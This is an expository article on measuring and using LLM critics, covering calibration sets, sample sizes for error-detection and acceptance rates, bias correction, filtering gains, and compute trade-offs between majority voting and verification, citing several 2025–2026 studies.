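A critic's benchmark rates may not hold for another generator, since stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. A user therefore needs to measure the rates on a sample of the solutions the critic will judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the basic method. People and the critic judge the same set of solutions, called the calibration set. The critic's acceptance rate is measured on the solutions that people found correct, and its error-detection rate on those they found incorrect. The people should not see the critic's verdicts, which could influence them. The critic should run with the same prompt, reasoning effort and number of attempts as in real use.

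The sample must contain enough flawed solutions to measure the detection rate and enough sound ones to measure the acceptance rate. For a rate p measured on n solutions of the relevant kind, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives the required n.

| Expected rate (%) | Solutions for a margin of 10 points | Solutions for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 35 | 138 |
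| 70 | 81 | 323 |
| 50 | 96 | 384 |

When flaws are rare, measuring the detection rate takes a lot of marking. If one solution in ten is flawed, finding 96 flawed ones means marking about 960 solutions, which would take about 1,440 hours at the Hard2Verify pace. Short solutions to school problems would take far less time.

Running the critic first, then marking separate random samples of the flagged and accepted solutions, takes less marking. In the first example, the critic flags 180 solutions and accepts 820. Marking 60 of the flagged solutions gives the share of correct flags to within about 13 percentage points. Marking 60 of the accepted solutions is less informative, because even if all 60 are sound, up to about 5% of the accepted solutions (41 of 820) could still be flawed. With 90 true flags, the detection rate could then be as low as 69%. Lowering the 5% limit to 1% would require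 marking about 300 accepted solutions and finding no flaws.

For problems with known answers, a program can compare the answers and label far more solutions than people can. Those labels miss flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, so users who care about the reasoning still need people to grade some solutions. A prompt or threshold chosen on the sample will look better there than it is, so users should hold back part of the sample for the final measurement.

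The two rates also help in estimating how often the generator is right. The share of solutions that the critic accepts is a biased estimate, but a standard correction removes the bias if the rates are accurate:

share of sound solutions = (share accepted − (1 − D)) / (A + D − 1)

In the first example, the critic accepts 82%, and the formula gives (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 90%. With a detection rate of 30%, it accepts 88%, and the formula gives (0.88 − 0.70) / 0.20, again 90%. But the second estimate is much less stable. An error of 2 points in the measured share of accepted solutions moves the first estimate by 2.5 points and the second by 10.

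*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the denominator, called J, along with both rates, the size of the calibration set and confidence intervals. It also warns against using one calibration set for several generators without a good reason. In its biology case study, J was near zero for one of the two models compared and very different for the other, and several correction methods then picked the wrong model as better with high confidence. In its mathematics case study, the models were nearly tied, so even a small remaining bias could have created a false winner.

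### When filtering pays

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of using a critic to filter a generator's solutions. Each generator wrote 64 solutions to each problem, the critic discarded those it judged wrong, and the score was the share of the remaining solutions that had the right answer. If the critic rejected all 64, the researchers scored the full set.

The clearest gain came from filtering with GPT-4o, which closed 75.7% of the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Over all the problems in a subject area, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of generators.

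Filtering out the solutions a critic rejects helps little when problems are very easy or very hard for the generator. Suppose the critic accepts 95% of right solutions and catches 60% of wrong ones. If 60% of the generator's solutions are right, filtering raises that share to 78%. If 95% are right, filtering adds less than 3 points because there are few errors to remove. On very hard problems, the critic also rejects many right solutions. If only 10% of solutions are right and the critic accepts half of those while still catching 60% of wrong ones, filtering raises the share to just 12%.

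Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well as GPT-4o as the critic at these extremes and with strong generators, only because neither helped much. A larger critic was most worth its cost on problems of medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the generator with a small test. They measured the critic's balanced accuracy on each candidate's solutions to half the problems and picked the candidate with the highest result. With Qwen3-32B as the critic, this chose the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model for easy problems, the 9B model for medium ones and the 27B model for hard ones. On the other half of the problems, the 2B model nearly matched the 27B model on easy problems, the 9B model nearly matched it on medium ones, and the 27B model was clearly better on hard ones. Sorting problems by difficulty normally requires known answers, but the amount of disagreement among eight attempts by Qwen2.5-3B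 served as a rough substitute and gave the same main trends.

A strong model can also cost less as a critic than as a generator. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time and Qwen3-4B alone 93.8%. When GPT-4o filtered Qwen3-4B's solutions, accuracy rose to 95.4%. GPT-4o's critiques were only about 40% as long as its own solutions, but that comparison leaves out the cost of reading Qwen3-4B's solutions, which averaged 551 tokens each. Qwen3-4B was also nearly as good without filtering. A reasoning-trained critic that writes thousands of tokens per verdict could easily cost more than the solutions it checks.

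### Writing more solutions or checking them

Zhou and colleagues compare filtering with taking one solution at random. Someone who can generate many attempts can also take the most common answer, which needs no critic. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares taking the most common answer with using a critic at equal compute.

They had the same model write S solutions and check each one V times, then took the solution with the highest average score. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute, counted in solutions, is

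C = S(1 + λV)

With eight solutions, four checks of each, and checks twice as long as solutions, C is 8 × (1 + 2 × 4), or 72. The fair comparison is therefore with the most common answer among 72 solutions. Earlier work compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions and ignored the compute used for checks, which made checking look efficient.

The table shows how much compute checking needed, as a multiple of what voting needed to reach its best score.

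| Model | How it became a critic | Problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompt only | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning-trained) | prompt only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

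Voting did better than checking at every small budget. It stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking overtook it only after that. The gains from checking were largest on hard problems, up to 30% relative on the hardest level of MATH, probably because the right answer to a hard problem is often not the most common one, but a good critic can still pick it out.

QwQ-32B, the only reasoning-trained model in the comparison, needed less extra compute than the others to beat voting. This is weak evidence, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so most of the other gains are only a few problems each.

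Singhi and colleagues also measured how the best split between solutions and checks changes as the compute budget C grows. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split would have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

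These results apply only where answers can be compared. Two proofs of the same theorem have no final answers to count, so voting can't choose between them and the user needs a critic or a human reader. The critics in the study also date from 2024 and early 2025. Fine-tuning cut the compute that Llama-3.1-8B needed as a critic by up to 16 times, so a better critic could change the point at which checking becomes worthwhile.

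### Checking only some answers

A user can also save compute by sending only doubtful solutions back for checking. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, tested this with Qwen3-4B. The model solved each problem, and a separate program then decided whether to accept the answer or have the same model check it. The checking prompt told the model to run at least two tests of the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem, and to change it only if a test failed.

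The table compares this selective policy with checking every answer and with one longer attempt. Tokens include everything that the model read and wrote.

| Problems | Policy | Right answers (%) | Tokens per problem | Right answers spoiled (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | One attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0 | 4,313 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Check every answer | 75.5 | 8,125 | 2.2 |
| MATH500 | Check some answers | 76.3 | 7,104 | 1.0 |
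| MATH500 | One attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0 | 5,124 | 0 |
| GSM8K | One attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 93.4 | 1,180 | 0 |
| GSM8K | Check every answer | 93.4 | 2,932 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | Check some answers | 94.5 | 1,335 | 0 |
| GSM8K | One attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 94.5 | 1,157 | 0 |

Selective checking changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than checking every answer did, and it used fewer tokens. But letting the model reason for longer the first time did about as well on both tests and used fewer tokens than either kind of checking.

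Most of the benefit came from unfinished attempts rather than from finding errors. On MATH500, 45.4% of first attempts hit the token limit. On GSM8K, only 38 of 1,319 did. Checking raised the accuracy of those 38 from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered that of the 1,281 finished attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple program that used signs such as an attempt's length and whether it had finished chose almost as well as a trained language model, reaching 75.9% on MATH500 against 76.3%.

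On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it fixed. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Dip and colleagues advise setting a sensible limit for the first attempt before adding a checker, and then checking selectively if the application needs explicit tests or a record of changed answers. They tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, which checked its own work. A stronger critic from another model family might find errors in finished attempts that Qwen3-4B missed.
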